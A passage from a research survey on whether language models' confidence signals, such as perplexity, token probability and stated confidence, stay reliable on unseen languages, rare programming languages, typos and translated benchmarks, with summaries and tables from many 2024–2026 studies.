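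Even the half-invented prompts had a lower average perplexity than ordinary Classical Chinese, because all the historical prompts use common names and constructions. A filter that rejects anything with a much higher perplexity than ordinary Classical Chinese would stop English but let most of the invented history through. It would catch the invented history only if it compared each prompt with similar prompts known to be true.

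In tests on English text, perplexity also detected some kinds of unfamiliar text much better than others. *AP-OOD* (2026) used the perplexity of Pythia-160M, a small model trained on a large, mostly English text collection, to separate familiar text from other kinds. The AUROC was 0.99 for Twitter posts, 0.86 for clinical text and 0.65 for posts from the forum 4chan. For a set of reports it was 0.48, no better than chance.

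### Doubt in the probabilities but not in the words

Classical Chinese has many set phrases for not knowing, so the model had plenty of examples of how to express doubt. Chen and colleagues sampled 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and found these phrases in 8.3% of the continuations for familiar questions but only 3.5% for out-of-distribution questions.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the training text uses these phrases. In the histories, an official often begins an answer to the emperor with "this foolish minister does not know" and then answers in detail. The phrase is a courtesy used with familiar kinds of question, so the model reproduces it when answering them. The researchers call the difference only suggestive (p = 0.023), because the seven measurements come from successive stages of a single training run and are not independent. Counting set phrases is also a crude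 measure of doubt. The safer conclusion is that expressed doubt did not increase on unfamiliar questions. It also showed no upward trend during training, while the perplexity gap between real and invented events grew.

They repeated both tests on four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese models from the company rinna, with 30 prompts per group for perplexity and a separate set of questions for expressed doubt:

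| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, invented / real | Perplexity, half-invented / real | Doubt, familiar questions | Doubt, out-of-distribution questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 4.24 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 2.57 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 3.24 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 3.78 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
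| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 3.87 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 1.71 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The perplexity result did not replicate in the two smaller Japanese models, where invented events had a lower average perplexity than real ones, though not significantly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to separate real from invented history. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 Small separated the two with only 124 million parameters. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the Japanese training text contains less history.

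No model expressed significantly more doubt about out-of-distribution questions than about familiar ones. The Japanese test had only five questions of each kind, and the English test had ten familiar and twenty out-of-distribution questions, so they could have missed a modest difference. But the models rarely expressed doubt about either kind of question in either language. For example, GPT-2 XL continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

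An engineer can compute an internal signal, such as perplexity, from the model's probabilities or activations. An expressed signal, such as "I don't know" or a stated confidence, is part of the text that a user reads. These experiments show that a model can have an internal signal without an expressed one. Chen and colleagues conclude that expressing ignorance requires explicit training. This fits their results, but they tested only base models of at most 1.56 billion parameters, and much larger base models may behave differently.

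Developers train commercial assistants to decline some questions, but this has not solved the problem for rarer languages. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) gave five large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, tasks in 203 languages and explicitly allowed them to refuse. On stories, conversations, translation and programming, the models usually attempted more than 94% of the tasks but got far fewer right. Many of these languages are probably low-resource rather than unseen. The prompts were machine-translated, so bad translations may have caused some of the errors.

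Mukherjee and colleagues also used 20 differently worded English prompts to ask each model which languages it supports. Llama 4 Maverick listed from 1 to 183 languages, depending on the prompt. The team then had it write a sentence in each language it had listed and checked the results with a language identifier. English was the only language that passed the check for all 20 prompts. A model's own list of languages is therefore a poor guide to when it should decline a question.

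### A model that reads text as images

PIXEL is a language model that reads text as an image, so it needs neither a vocabulary nor byte tokens. A program renders the text and cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. In training, the model learns to reconstruct hidden squares. Its developers pretrained it on English Wikipedia and English books, so most scripts other than Latin are new or nearly new to it.

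Radu, Zullich and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Uncertainty in Semantic Language Modeling with PIXELS*, used Monte Carlo dropout to measure the model's uncertainty on 18 languages in seven scripts. They ran the model 100 times on each image, switching off random units each time, then calculated the standard deviation of the predictions for each pixel and averaged it over the image.

Uncertainty was highest for Chinese characters and Ge'ez, the script of Amharic, and also high for Arabic and Korean. These high scores could be a response to unfamiliar scripts, but Cyrillic had lower uncertainty than Latin, the script of the training text. Radu and colleagues point out that Latin and Cyrillic letters overlap because both scripts descend from Greek. This resemblance might explain why Cyrillic scores close to Latin, but not why it scores lower. Visual complexity could also play a part, since a dense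 Chinese character has more pixels to get wrong than a Latin letter.

The model's uncertainty predicted its error poorly. The model had low uncertainty on many images that it reconstructed badly, and this mismatch was worst on a question-answering set in nine languages. Of the three datasets, a set of English sentences had the highest uncertainty, even though the model reconstructed English better than the other languages.

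Part of the mismatch is expected because Monte Carlo dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty, while reconstruction error also includes an aleatoric part, since several words may fit equally well in a hidden stretch of text. Averaging over a whole image can also hide a few very uncertain squares. The experiment measures errors in reconstructed pixels rather than wrong answers, so it doesn't show how well this signal would work for deciding when to defer.

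### Treating an unseen language as a known one

*Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (Yanuka, Giryes and Alper, 2026) shows another way a model can fail on a new language. The study tested two recognisers that transcribe speech as phonemes, the smallest sounds that distinguish words, on recordings in 43 languages that were not in either recogniser's training data.

Yanuka and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to find out which known language each recogniser's activations most resembled. The probe chooses among 16 of the training languages, and it assigned 28 or 29 of the 43 unseen languages to Thai, depending on the recogniser. These languages probably don't sound like Thai. The researchers think Thai is the probe's default for unfamiliar speech, since it has no "none of these" option.

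They then ranked the recordings in each unseen language by the probe's score for the assigned language and compared the top third with the bottom third. They looked separately at phonemes that the assigned language, such as Thai, lacks and phonemes that it shares with the unseen language. For phonemes that the assigned language lacks, the share transcribed correctly was lower in the top third, by 5.3 percentage points in one recogniser and 6.0 in the other. The recognisers mostly replaced the missed phonemes with phonemes of the assigned language. For shared phonemes, the share transcribed correctly was 1.5 and 2.9 points higher in the top third, so poor recordings probably don't explain the drop.

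Higher confidence in the guessed language therefore went with more of one kind of error. The effect is small, and for unseen languages it is only a correlation. But Yanuka and colleagues also ran an experiment on languages from the training data, in which they changed the part of the activations that encodes language to match another language. For phonemes that the other language lacks, both recognisers then got wrong more than 85% of those they had previously got right. Accuracy on phonemes that the two languages share fell much less. This makes it plausible that the recognisers' estimate of the language also causes the errors in unseen languages.

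Language identifiers, the programs that sort web pages by language, usually face a forced choice too, because they have to pick from a fixed list. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *GlotCC*, explain how one common design, fastText, can pick a language with high confidence even when the text is in a script absent from its training data. It cuts text into short character sequences and uses a formula to assign each sequence to one of a limited number of slots. A sequence from an unseen script often shares a slot with sequences from a known language, so the identifier counts it as evidence for that language.

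As a remedy, Kargaran and colleagues added 157 "undetermined" labels for scripts without reliable training text and trained each label on random characters from its script. This works because a script's characters are known even when no text is available. It can't help with an unseen language in Latin letters, because known languages use all the same characters. *OpenLID-v3* (2026), which describes another identifier, discusses a single "other" label for languages outside the identifier's list. It rejects this option because the only text for about 1,500 of the roughly 1,900 candidate languages was the Bible, which it treats as unreliable training data.

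The specific errors do not carry over to text models, because written text has no phonemes to replace. A single sound reveals little about its language, so a speech model has to rely on context, whereas one Ge'ez letter is enough to identify the script. Wolof in Latin letters is closer to the speech case, because many languages share those letters. Researchers have documented text models that reply in the wrong language, but the speech study does not establish that a text model makes more errors when it is more confident that an unseen language is one it knows.

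### Few tests use text in truly new languages

Very few studies measure a language model's uncertainty on text in a language that is certainly absent from its training data. One exception tested a classifier on tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages it was never trained on, and another found that entropy failed to flag unseen character strings. Most other work on such languages measures only how well the model performs. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), for example, found that translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two low-resource African languages, were often entirely made up, but it did not compare these failures with any confidence signal.

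*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on translation to and from 21 constructed languages. Translations into English were scored out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. The ten open models averaged 35.2 on languages that borrow their vocabulary from natural ones, such as Interlingua, and 14.5 on languages with invented vocabulary, such as Klingon. A useful confidence signal should therefore be higher for Interlingua than for Klingon, but the study did not measure confidence. The models may also have seen some of these languages in training, since texts in many of them are available online.

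In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) guarantee that a language is new to the model by creating it. They consistently replace each letter of a language such as French or Hindi with another, which preserves the grammar but makes the words unrecognisable. Without help, GPT-5.1 translated the result into unrelated text. When it was given a dictionary, sample translations and notes on grammar, only 11.9% of its translations into English scored above the lowest possible grade.

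Bafna and colleagues measured the quality of the model's output, not its confidence, but their method would suit a calibration test well. They already used it on multiple-choice exam questions, and replacing letters does not change the right answers. Researchers could therefore compare a model's confidence and accuracy on the same questions in ordinary French and in disguised French, which differ only in surface form.

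## Does confidence track unfamiliar code, constructs and wording?

Computer code allows a similar comparison without any disguise. Researchers can set the same problem in dozens of programming languages, from Python, which is common in public code, to languages few people use. They don't need native speakers to mark the answers, because a computer can run each generated program and count it as correct if it passes every test. Tests can miss bugs, but they apply the same standard in every language. The comparison with human languages is limited because programming languages share many keywords, symbols and English variable names. Even a rare one is seldom as new to a model as an unseen script.

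### An early benchmark with Java code

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, an open model from Meta, on functions from well-known Java projects. The model had to predict a missing token or guess a function's name from its body. They then tested it on three kinds of changed code, each in three steps of increasing distance:

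- *Time*: later releases of the same projects, up to January 2022, by the same authors.
- *Project*: three projects left out of the fine-tuning data.
- *Author*: code by other programmers.

Distance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between token frequencies, was much larger for new projects (1.54 to 1.99) than for later releases (0.15 to 0.32). The score for guessing function names fell from 53.6 to 46.8 out of 100 on the most distant project, but only from 48.0 to 46.9 on the latest releases.

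Li and colleagues compared the model's plain token probability with five other methods. In a separate test, they measured how well each method told code from a familiar project from code written for a very different purpose:

| Method | How it works | Effect on ECE | Finding wrong predictions | AUROC for unfamiliar code | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | Takes the top token probability | – | – | 0.70 | 1× |
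| Temperature scaling | Rescales the probabilities | Large improvement | Better | 0.71 | 2× |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Switches off random units | Large improvement | Better | 0.69–0.73 | 94× |
| Ensemble | Averages separately trained models | Small improvement | Among the best | 0.64–0.67 | 50× |
| Mutation testing | Disturbs the model's weights and counts changed predictions | Large improvement | No better | 0.77–0.78 | 124× |
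| Dissector | Checks whether confidence grows from layer to layer | No improvement | Among the best | 0.74–0.75 | 3× |

The ensemble was among the best methods for finding wrong predictions but worse than plain probability at recognising unfamiliar code. Mutation testing had the opposite pattern. All the methods became worse at finding errors as the code became less like the fine-tuning data, which is also where errors were most common.

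The code was new only relative to the fine-tuning data. CodeLlama had probably seen these popular projects during its original training, and all of them are in Java, one of the most common languages. The tasks also involved single tokens and names, while current models write whole programs.

### Calibration within many groups at once

A confidence signal can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for every language. Suppose a model gives 100 programs a confidence of 0.7, and 70 of them are right. If 60 of the 75 Python programs are right and 10 of the 25 Rust programs are right, the accuracy is 80% for Python and 40% for Rust. Ordinary recalibration would leave the 0.7 unchanged because it matches the accuracy across all 100 programs.

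Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level within each of many groups, which may overlap. A long Rust program, for example, belongs to both the "Rust" group and the "long" group. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, applied the idea to code, with groups based on programming language, length and complexity. They define the error of a group g as

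error(g) = Σ_m P(m | g) × (accuracy_gm − confidence_gm)²

where m runs over the confidence levels and P(m | g) is the share of the group's programs at level m. Confidence is multicalibrated if the error of every group, multiplied by the group's share of all programs, is below a chosen tolerance.

One algorithm they tested, iterative grouped histogram binning, works as follows:

1. Round every confidence to the nearest of 20 levels.
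2. Stop if every group is within the tolerance.
3. Otherwise, find the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error. In the example, this is Rust at 0.7, which contributes 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225. Python contributes 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.0075.
4. Shift the confidence of all programs in that combination by the gap. Rust moves from 0.7 to 0.4.
5. Round again and return to step 2, because the shift may have disturbed another group, such as long programs.

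With a small enough tolerance, the next round would move Python to 0.8. But Campos and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.05, so the algorithm would stop at once and leave Rust's confidence 30 points too high. This may be why the algorithm performed worst of their six recalibration methods in six of eight comparisons.

A second algorithm, iterative grouped linear binning, did much better. It corrects larger groups of programs together, such as all Rust programs with a confidence of 0.7 or less, and fits a two-parameter rescaling instead of a single shift. It stops when the Brier score on held-out programs no longer improves.

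Campos and colleagues tested three open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters on three sets of programming problems, two of them multilingual. The starting confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole output, including any reasoning. They report the Brier skill score, 1 − Brier / (a(1 − a)), where a is accuracy. The score is zero if the confidence on every problem equals the overall accuracy, and negative for anything worse.

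Averaged over the eight published combinations of model and problem set, the skill score was −0.73 before recalibration, 0.15 after ordinary Platt scaling and about 0.35 after linear binning. The abstract gives a gain of 0.37 over ordinary recalibration, but the published results average closer to 0.20. A simpler method that adds one constant per group also reached about 0.35, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing a program's group, and less from the stricter guarantee of multicalibration.

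Unlike Platt scaling, group corrections can also improve the ranking, because they can move Rust programs below Python programs that had the same confidence. On one of the multilingual sets, a rule that accepts programs with a confidence of at least 0.5 classified 28.8% of DeepSeek's programs correctly before recalibration, 73.4% after Platt scaling and 84.6% after linear binning. The Platt result is only 2.2 points better than the 71.2% that reversing the original rule would have given.

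Campos and colleagues give the squared error by language for Qwen3-Coder-30B on McEval, a set covering 40 languages. Taking square roots gives the typical gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Language | Before recalibration | Platt scaling | Linear binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Lua | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rust | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Programming language was the most useful single way to group the programs. In Rust, for example, the model's confidence remained badly miscalibrated after one correction was applied to all languages. In Lua, however, the group correction did no better than Platt scaling. These estimates are rough because McEval has only about 43 problems per language. Rust is widely used, so a shortage of training text may not explain the miscalibration. Campos and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

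More importantly, the study split its data by problem rather than by language, so the recalibration methods were fitted on marked solutions in the same languages they were tested on. The study therefore shows how to correct confidence in a less common language when some marked solutions in that language are available, but not when there are none.

### Signals that carry over to new code

A later study does hold out whole programming languages. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether given programs were correct, then tried to predict when the models' yes-or-no answers were right. They trained predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another of the three.

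The best predictor for Qwen3-Coder used only a small part of the model's activations. To find that part, the researchers ran the model on two programs, copied part of the activations from the first run into the second, and learned which part made the second run's verdict match the first's. They then trained a probe on that part alone. In new languages, the probe's AUROC was 0.09 higher than that of the model's own confidence, close to the 0.11 advantage in the training language. But the advantage did not carry over consistently to gpt-oss or to a different set of problems. All three languages also have plentiful data, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones.

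Predictors of whether the program itself was correct carried over better between problem sets, but largely because they identified problems that the model tended to fail. They were much worse at picking the correct program from several attempts at the same problem. A high AUROC over a mixed set of problems can hide this weakness.

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, looked for the individual lines that were wrong. Stronger models repaired each failed program with as few edits as they could, and the edited lines counted as errors. One of the signals was a form of self-consistency: they generated five more versions of a program and measured how much of each line survived in them. The table gives results for programs by GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short exercises, and RepoCod, which draws on real GitHub projects:

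| Signal | AUROC, exercises | AUROC, real projects | Skill score on real projects after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Stated confidence | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Probe trained on the other problem sets | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with five new versions | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Stated confidence was excellent on the exercises and poor on real projects, so testing it on exercises alone would have been misleading. Agreement between versions performed best on real projects. Gros and Devanbu suggest this is because the models learned from GitHub. If so, RepoCod was new to the probe but not entirely new to GPT-4o, and agreement might do worse on code the model has never seen. Agreement also needed marked examples from RepoCod to produce usable probabilities, since its skill score before Platt scaling was −0.02.

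Other recent work on deferral in code models does not test unfamiliar input. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 13 uncertainty signals on seven models that detect defects and security flaws. Recalibration cut the ECE of one signal from 0.72 to 0.001, but it still ranked predictions worse than the better signals did. All their test data came from the same sources as the training data, and they leave changing code to future work. Their short paper *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026) proposes passing doubtful cases to program-analysis tools, also without testing on shifted input.

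None of these experiments isolates a new construct, such as a language feature introduced after a model's training. Later Java releases contain some new constructs, but they are mixed with a lot of unchanged code.

### Rephrased instructions and different answers

A good confidence signal should stay the same when only the wording of a request changes, and should usually change when the meaning of the answer does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turned this idea into three measures and applied them to 10 confidence methods on 11 models, using English questions with short factual answers.

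*Robustness* measures how consistent the model's confidence is when the instructions are reworded. The model answers each question under ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence, comparing only answers with the same meaning. *Stability* uses the same formula for ten answers sampled with one prompt. *Sensitivity* groups those ten answers by meaning and measures how much more confidence differs between the most common and least common groups than within the most common group.

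On science questions, the averages over all models included:

| Method | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
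| Probe that reads the answer | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Nearly all the methods were robust and stable, but their confidence scores changed little when the meaning of the answer changed. The clearest case is the probe that uses only the question, which gives every answer to a question the same confidence. It still ranks right answers above wrong ones as well as token probability does, because it distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues showed that a method based only on each question's difficulty can reach an AUROC of 0.83 with almost perfect calibration. Such a method helps to decide which questions to defer, but it can't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

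The sensitivity scores need some caution. Platt scaling lowered sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04 and raised robustness and stability, without changing the ranking, because it squeezed the confidence scores into a narrower range. The same effect could explain part of the apparent stability of other methods. High sensitivity is also not always desirable. For example, Lyon and Marseille are different answers to "What is the capital of France?", but both deserve a confidence near zero. The measure also ignores the direction of the change in confidence, so a method can score well by giving the wrong answer more confidence.

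Xia and colleagues' test of rephrasing was also mild, because it changed the instructions but never the question. Robustness to a reworded instruction such as "provide an answer" does not imply robustness to a question in unfamiliar wording.

### Typos and dialect

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on French questions with spelling errors. They took 4,200 questions from seven tasks and left out apostrophes, removed accents or added keyboard typos. In the stronger version, they altered about 10% of the words, or 5% when leaving out apostrophes.

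A few spelling errors in the French questions lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The Brier score got worse for every model, but ECE changed by less than 0.01, and for one model it improved slightly. ECE varied far more between models, from 0.04 to 0.24 on the original questions. For a language with as much training text as French, a few spelling errors seem to do little harm to calibration on average.

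Averages can hide unstable individual decisions. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a search for typos that would change the decisions of a model called Laya, and a few typos were often enough. The model's original confidence did not predict which decisions would change, since those made with 0.99 or even 0.9999 confidence could be either fragile or robust. Ordinary users' typos would change fewer decisions because they aren't chosen for that purpose, but high confidence does not protect against someone who deliberately picks the spelling.

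Heavier noise can also make confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports tests on LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On school mathematics problems, human typos lowered the AUROC of its confidence from 0.666 to 0.633, and swapping characters lowered it to 0.575. A signal read from the model's internal representations reached 0.781 on the human typos, so much of the information about likely errors was still in those representations, though the model's ordinary confidence did not reflect it.

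Dialect doesn't necessarily make calibration worse. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports that Jev, a model built to make decisions about text, had a calibration error of 0.063 on an Indian English task, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks. This contradicted the paper's initial hypothesis that Jev would be less well calibrated on Indian English. But the dialect task had only 266 items, and the other 21 models tested on it all had errors of at least 0.181, so Jev's low error may have more to do with the model than with dialect.

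## Are worse scores in low-resource languages a fault of the confidence or of harder questions?

Models answer fewer questions correctly in low-resource languages, and on hard questions their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly in any language. The raw gaps in the surveys described earlier could therefore have either or both of two causes. A model's confidence may be a weaker signal in Yoruba than in English, or the same questions may be harder for the model in Yoruba. A better way of reading the model's uncertainty could help with the first problem, but the second requires a model that is better at Yoruba.

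### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in the stated confidence of 11 models, using only English questions. On science trivia, Llama 3.1 8B was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.05. On 86 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, it was right 34% of the time, stated 89% confidence on average and had an ECE of 0.57. Most of the gaps between languages in the surveys are smaller than the gap between these two English tests.

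Trivia and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test in which only the difficulty varies. The prompt gives the sex and minimum age of an American, and the model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true chance comes from US government life tables. The models were overconfident at one year, stating 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%, and underconfident at 20 years, stating 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. Some models had evidently been trained on the life tables, but the pattern remained in answers that showed no sign of this.

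The true chance rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, while stated confidence rose by only 46. Michael and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean, in which confidence moves less than accuracy because it is a noisy measure of it. The effect was much weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other six models.

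If questions are harder for a model in a low-resource language, the hard-easy effect alone would make the model more overconfident there. But that effect concerns only how high confidence is, so it leaves open whether confidence is also worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in these languages, which matters more for deferral.

### African languages and English on the same exam questions

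Grimbly tested ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families and based most of the analysis on seven, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three more models, tuned for African languages, scored no better than guessing even in English, so Grimbly could not assess their confidence. The main test was AfriMMLU, with 500 four-option exam questions in English and 16 African languages. A second test, AfriXNLI, has 600 items per language on whether one sentence follows from another. Grimbly asked each question once for every rotation of its options, to cancel out any preference for an option letter. The instructions were always in English.

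On AfriMMLU, token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The models answered 69% of the questions correctly in English and 35% in the African languages. On AfriXNLI, the AUROCs were 0.78 and 0.58.

Having fewer right answers does not by itself produce this gap. Suppose a model gets 80 English questions right and 20 wrong. These make 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and with an AUROC of 0.82 the right answer has higher confidence in 1,312 of them. Discarding 60 of the right answers at random lowers accuracy to 50% and leaves 400 pairs. Because the remaining right answers are a random sample, the right answer should still have higher confidence in about 328 of these pairs, which again gives an AUROC of 0.82. When Grimbly discarded right English answers until accuracy matched that in the African languages, the gap over all ten models barely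 changed, from 0.219 to 0.223.

ECE behaves differently, because an overconfident model's ECE falls as its accuracy rises even if its confidence stays the same, as in the earlier example of English and Swahili. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models after giving less weight to the more accurate model's correct answers, and in some settings more than half of the ECE rankings reversed. But this reweighting can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident, because its correct answers count for much less. It also cannot resolve the question about ranking, since it leaves AUROC unchanged for the same reason that random discarding does.

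To take account of difficulty, Grimbly had to choose English questions by how hard they are. The main difficulty score is the share of 5,226 other open models, recorded on a public leaderboard, that got the English question wrong. A second score uses the errors of the other models in the study. The accuracy-matched comparison then works as follows:

1. Sort the English questions from hardest to easiest.
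2. Starting with the hardest, add questions until the model's English accuracy has risen to its African accuracy.
3. Compute the English AUROC on these questions only and compare it with the African AUROC on all questions.

A variant keeps every English question but gives harder ones more weight until the accuracies match.

The equal-difficulty comparison keeps all the questions and compares like with like:

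1. Sort the questions into ten equal groups by English difficulty.
2. Within each group, compute one AUROC for the English answers and one for the African answers.
3. Average the ten values for each language group and take the difference.

An ordinary AUROC partly reflects how well confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. The English questions within a group are about equally hard, so this adds little to the AUROC there.

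The results for token probability on AfriMMLU were:

| English questions used | African minus English AUROC, leaderboard score | African minus English AUROC, second score |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.216 | −0.216 |
| Harder half | −0.084 | −0.059 |
| Hardest tenth | +0.060 | +0.202 |
| Hardest, until accuracy matches | +0.015 | +0.024 |
| The same, with the African languages limited to those questions too | −0.046 | −0.062 |
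| All, reweighted until accuracy matches | −0.001 | −0.048 |
| All, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.157 |

Matching the questions on accuracy nearly removes the gap because the models' confidence is also a poor guide to correctness on hard English questions. On the hardest tenth, by the leaderboard score, English AUROC was only 0.54. ECE in the African languages was 0.19 higher than in English across all questions but 0.09 lower on the accuracy-matched questions, many of which the models answered confidently and wrongly.

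When questions are equally difficult in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remains, depending on the difficulty score and on how much weight each group gets. The leaderboard score probably corrects too little for difficulty, because it predicts the tested models' errors less well. The other score may correct too much, because seven of the ten models are from the Qwen family and make many of the same mistakes.

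The two methods disagree even more on AfriXNLI. The African languages scored better by 0.06 to 0.10 after matching on accuracy, but most or all of the original gap remained after matching questions on their difficulty in English.

### Why the two explanations cannot yet be separated

Neither adjustment makes the questions equally hard for the model. The accuracy-matched comparison selects English questions with unusual content. For example, questions on global facts make up 21% of the benchmark but 37% of the harder English questions. A model may get these questions wrong because it has learned something false, but get an easy question in Ewe wrong because it can't read the question. Even if accuracy is the same in both cases, there is little reason to expect confidence to behave the same way.

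The equal-difficulty comparison has the opposite problem, because a question that is easy in English can be very hard in Ewe. In the four easiest groups, the models were 46 to 56 percentage points less accurate in the African languages than in English. Accuracy on the same question in English and in the African languages correlated at only 0.35 on AfriMMLU and 0.15 on AfriXNLI. A more accurate name for the comparison is therefore *equal English difficulty*.

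The AUROC gap was also largest where the accuracy gap was largest (a correlation of 0.86), and on the fitted line it is near zero where the accuracies are equal. This does not establish that harder questions explain the AUROC gap, because the accuracies were close only on the hardest questions, where both were near the 25% expected from guessing and confidence ranked answers poorly in either language. A decisive test would need questions that a model answers equally well in both languages, at an accuracy well above chance, and that are not unusual in some other way.

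On the reading-comprehension benchmark Belebele, 14 combinations of model and African language reached at least 50% accuracy. African AUROC was 0.11 higher than AUROC on accuracy-matched English questions, but these were again the hardest English questions, so the result has the same weakness. Grimbly concludes that the remaining gap could come from weaker confidence or from harder questions. We agree, but the evidence does rule out two simpler claims: that the gap is only a side effect of fewer right answers, and that the gap alone shows that confidence is a worse signal in African languages.

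### When parallel questions count as equally difficult

Many researchers compare translations of the same questions and assume this controls for difficulty. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 25 decision models of 26 to 57 billion parameters. A decision model is a language model fine-tuned to give a probability for each option of a set question, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. The tests covered English and 13 other languages, with the largest losses in Tamil and Swahili.

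Accuracy outside English was 3.5 percentage points lower on average and confidence only 1.8 points lower, so a confidence threshold set in English accepts more wrong answers in other languages. AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.867, and in Tamil from 0.895 to 0.853. Du and colleagues conclude that confidence falls less than accuracy and also separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

The numbers are sound, but harder questions would produce roughly the same ones. Confidence falls half as much as accuracy, which is the hard-easy effect again. Grimbly found that AUROC, which measures ranking, rises with accuracy along a single line for English and African results, by about 0.059 for every 10 points of accuracy. At that slope, AUROC would fall by 0.021 for the average language and 0.046 for Tamil. Du and colleagues measured losses of 0.022 and 0.042. This is only a rough check, since the models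 and tasks differ and the line flattens at high accuracy.

Du and colleagues also provide good evidence that parallel questions are not equally difficult. They gave all 25 models the same items in a human translation and a language model's translation. The models were more accurate on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the models were right 81.2% of the time on human translations, 87.1% on the language model's translations and 91.2% in English.

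Calibration also changed when only the translator differed. On reading questions in Tamil, confidence exceeded accuracy by 3.9 points with the human translation and by 0.6 points with the language model's. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translations stay closer to the English source, which makes the questions easier for models to answer.

Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same Tamil items, the eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy compared with English, while the 13 built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. Parallel questions are a good way to measure how a change of language affects a given model, but they can't show whether the change affected its confidence directly or only through its accuracy.

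*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) instead used regression to adjust for accuracy, testing 23 versions of open models in seven languages. Language was still associated with calibration error after the adjustment. AUROC differed less consistently between languages, with English scoring significantly higher than four of the other six. However, all seven languages have plenty of training text, and adjusting for accuracy is not the same as adjusting for the difficulty of each question.

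### Model size, translation and stated confidence

The AUROC gap between English and the African languages was wider in larger models. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5's AUROC rose from 0.818 to 0.895 in English and from 0.575 to 0.631 in the African languages, so the gap grew from 0.243 to 0.264. In Qwen3 it grew from 0.187 to 0.247. AUROC improved in both language groups, but English gained more because its accuracy rose more. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English and from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

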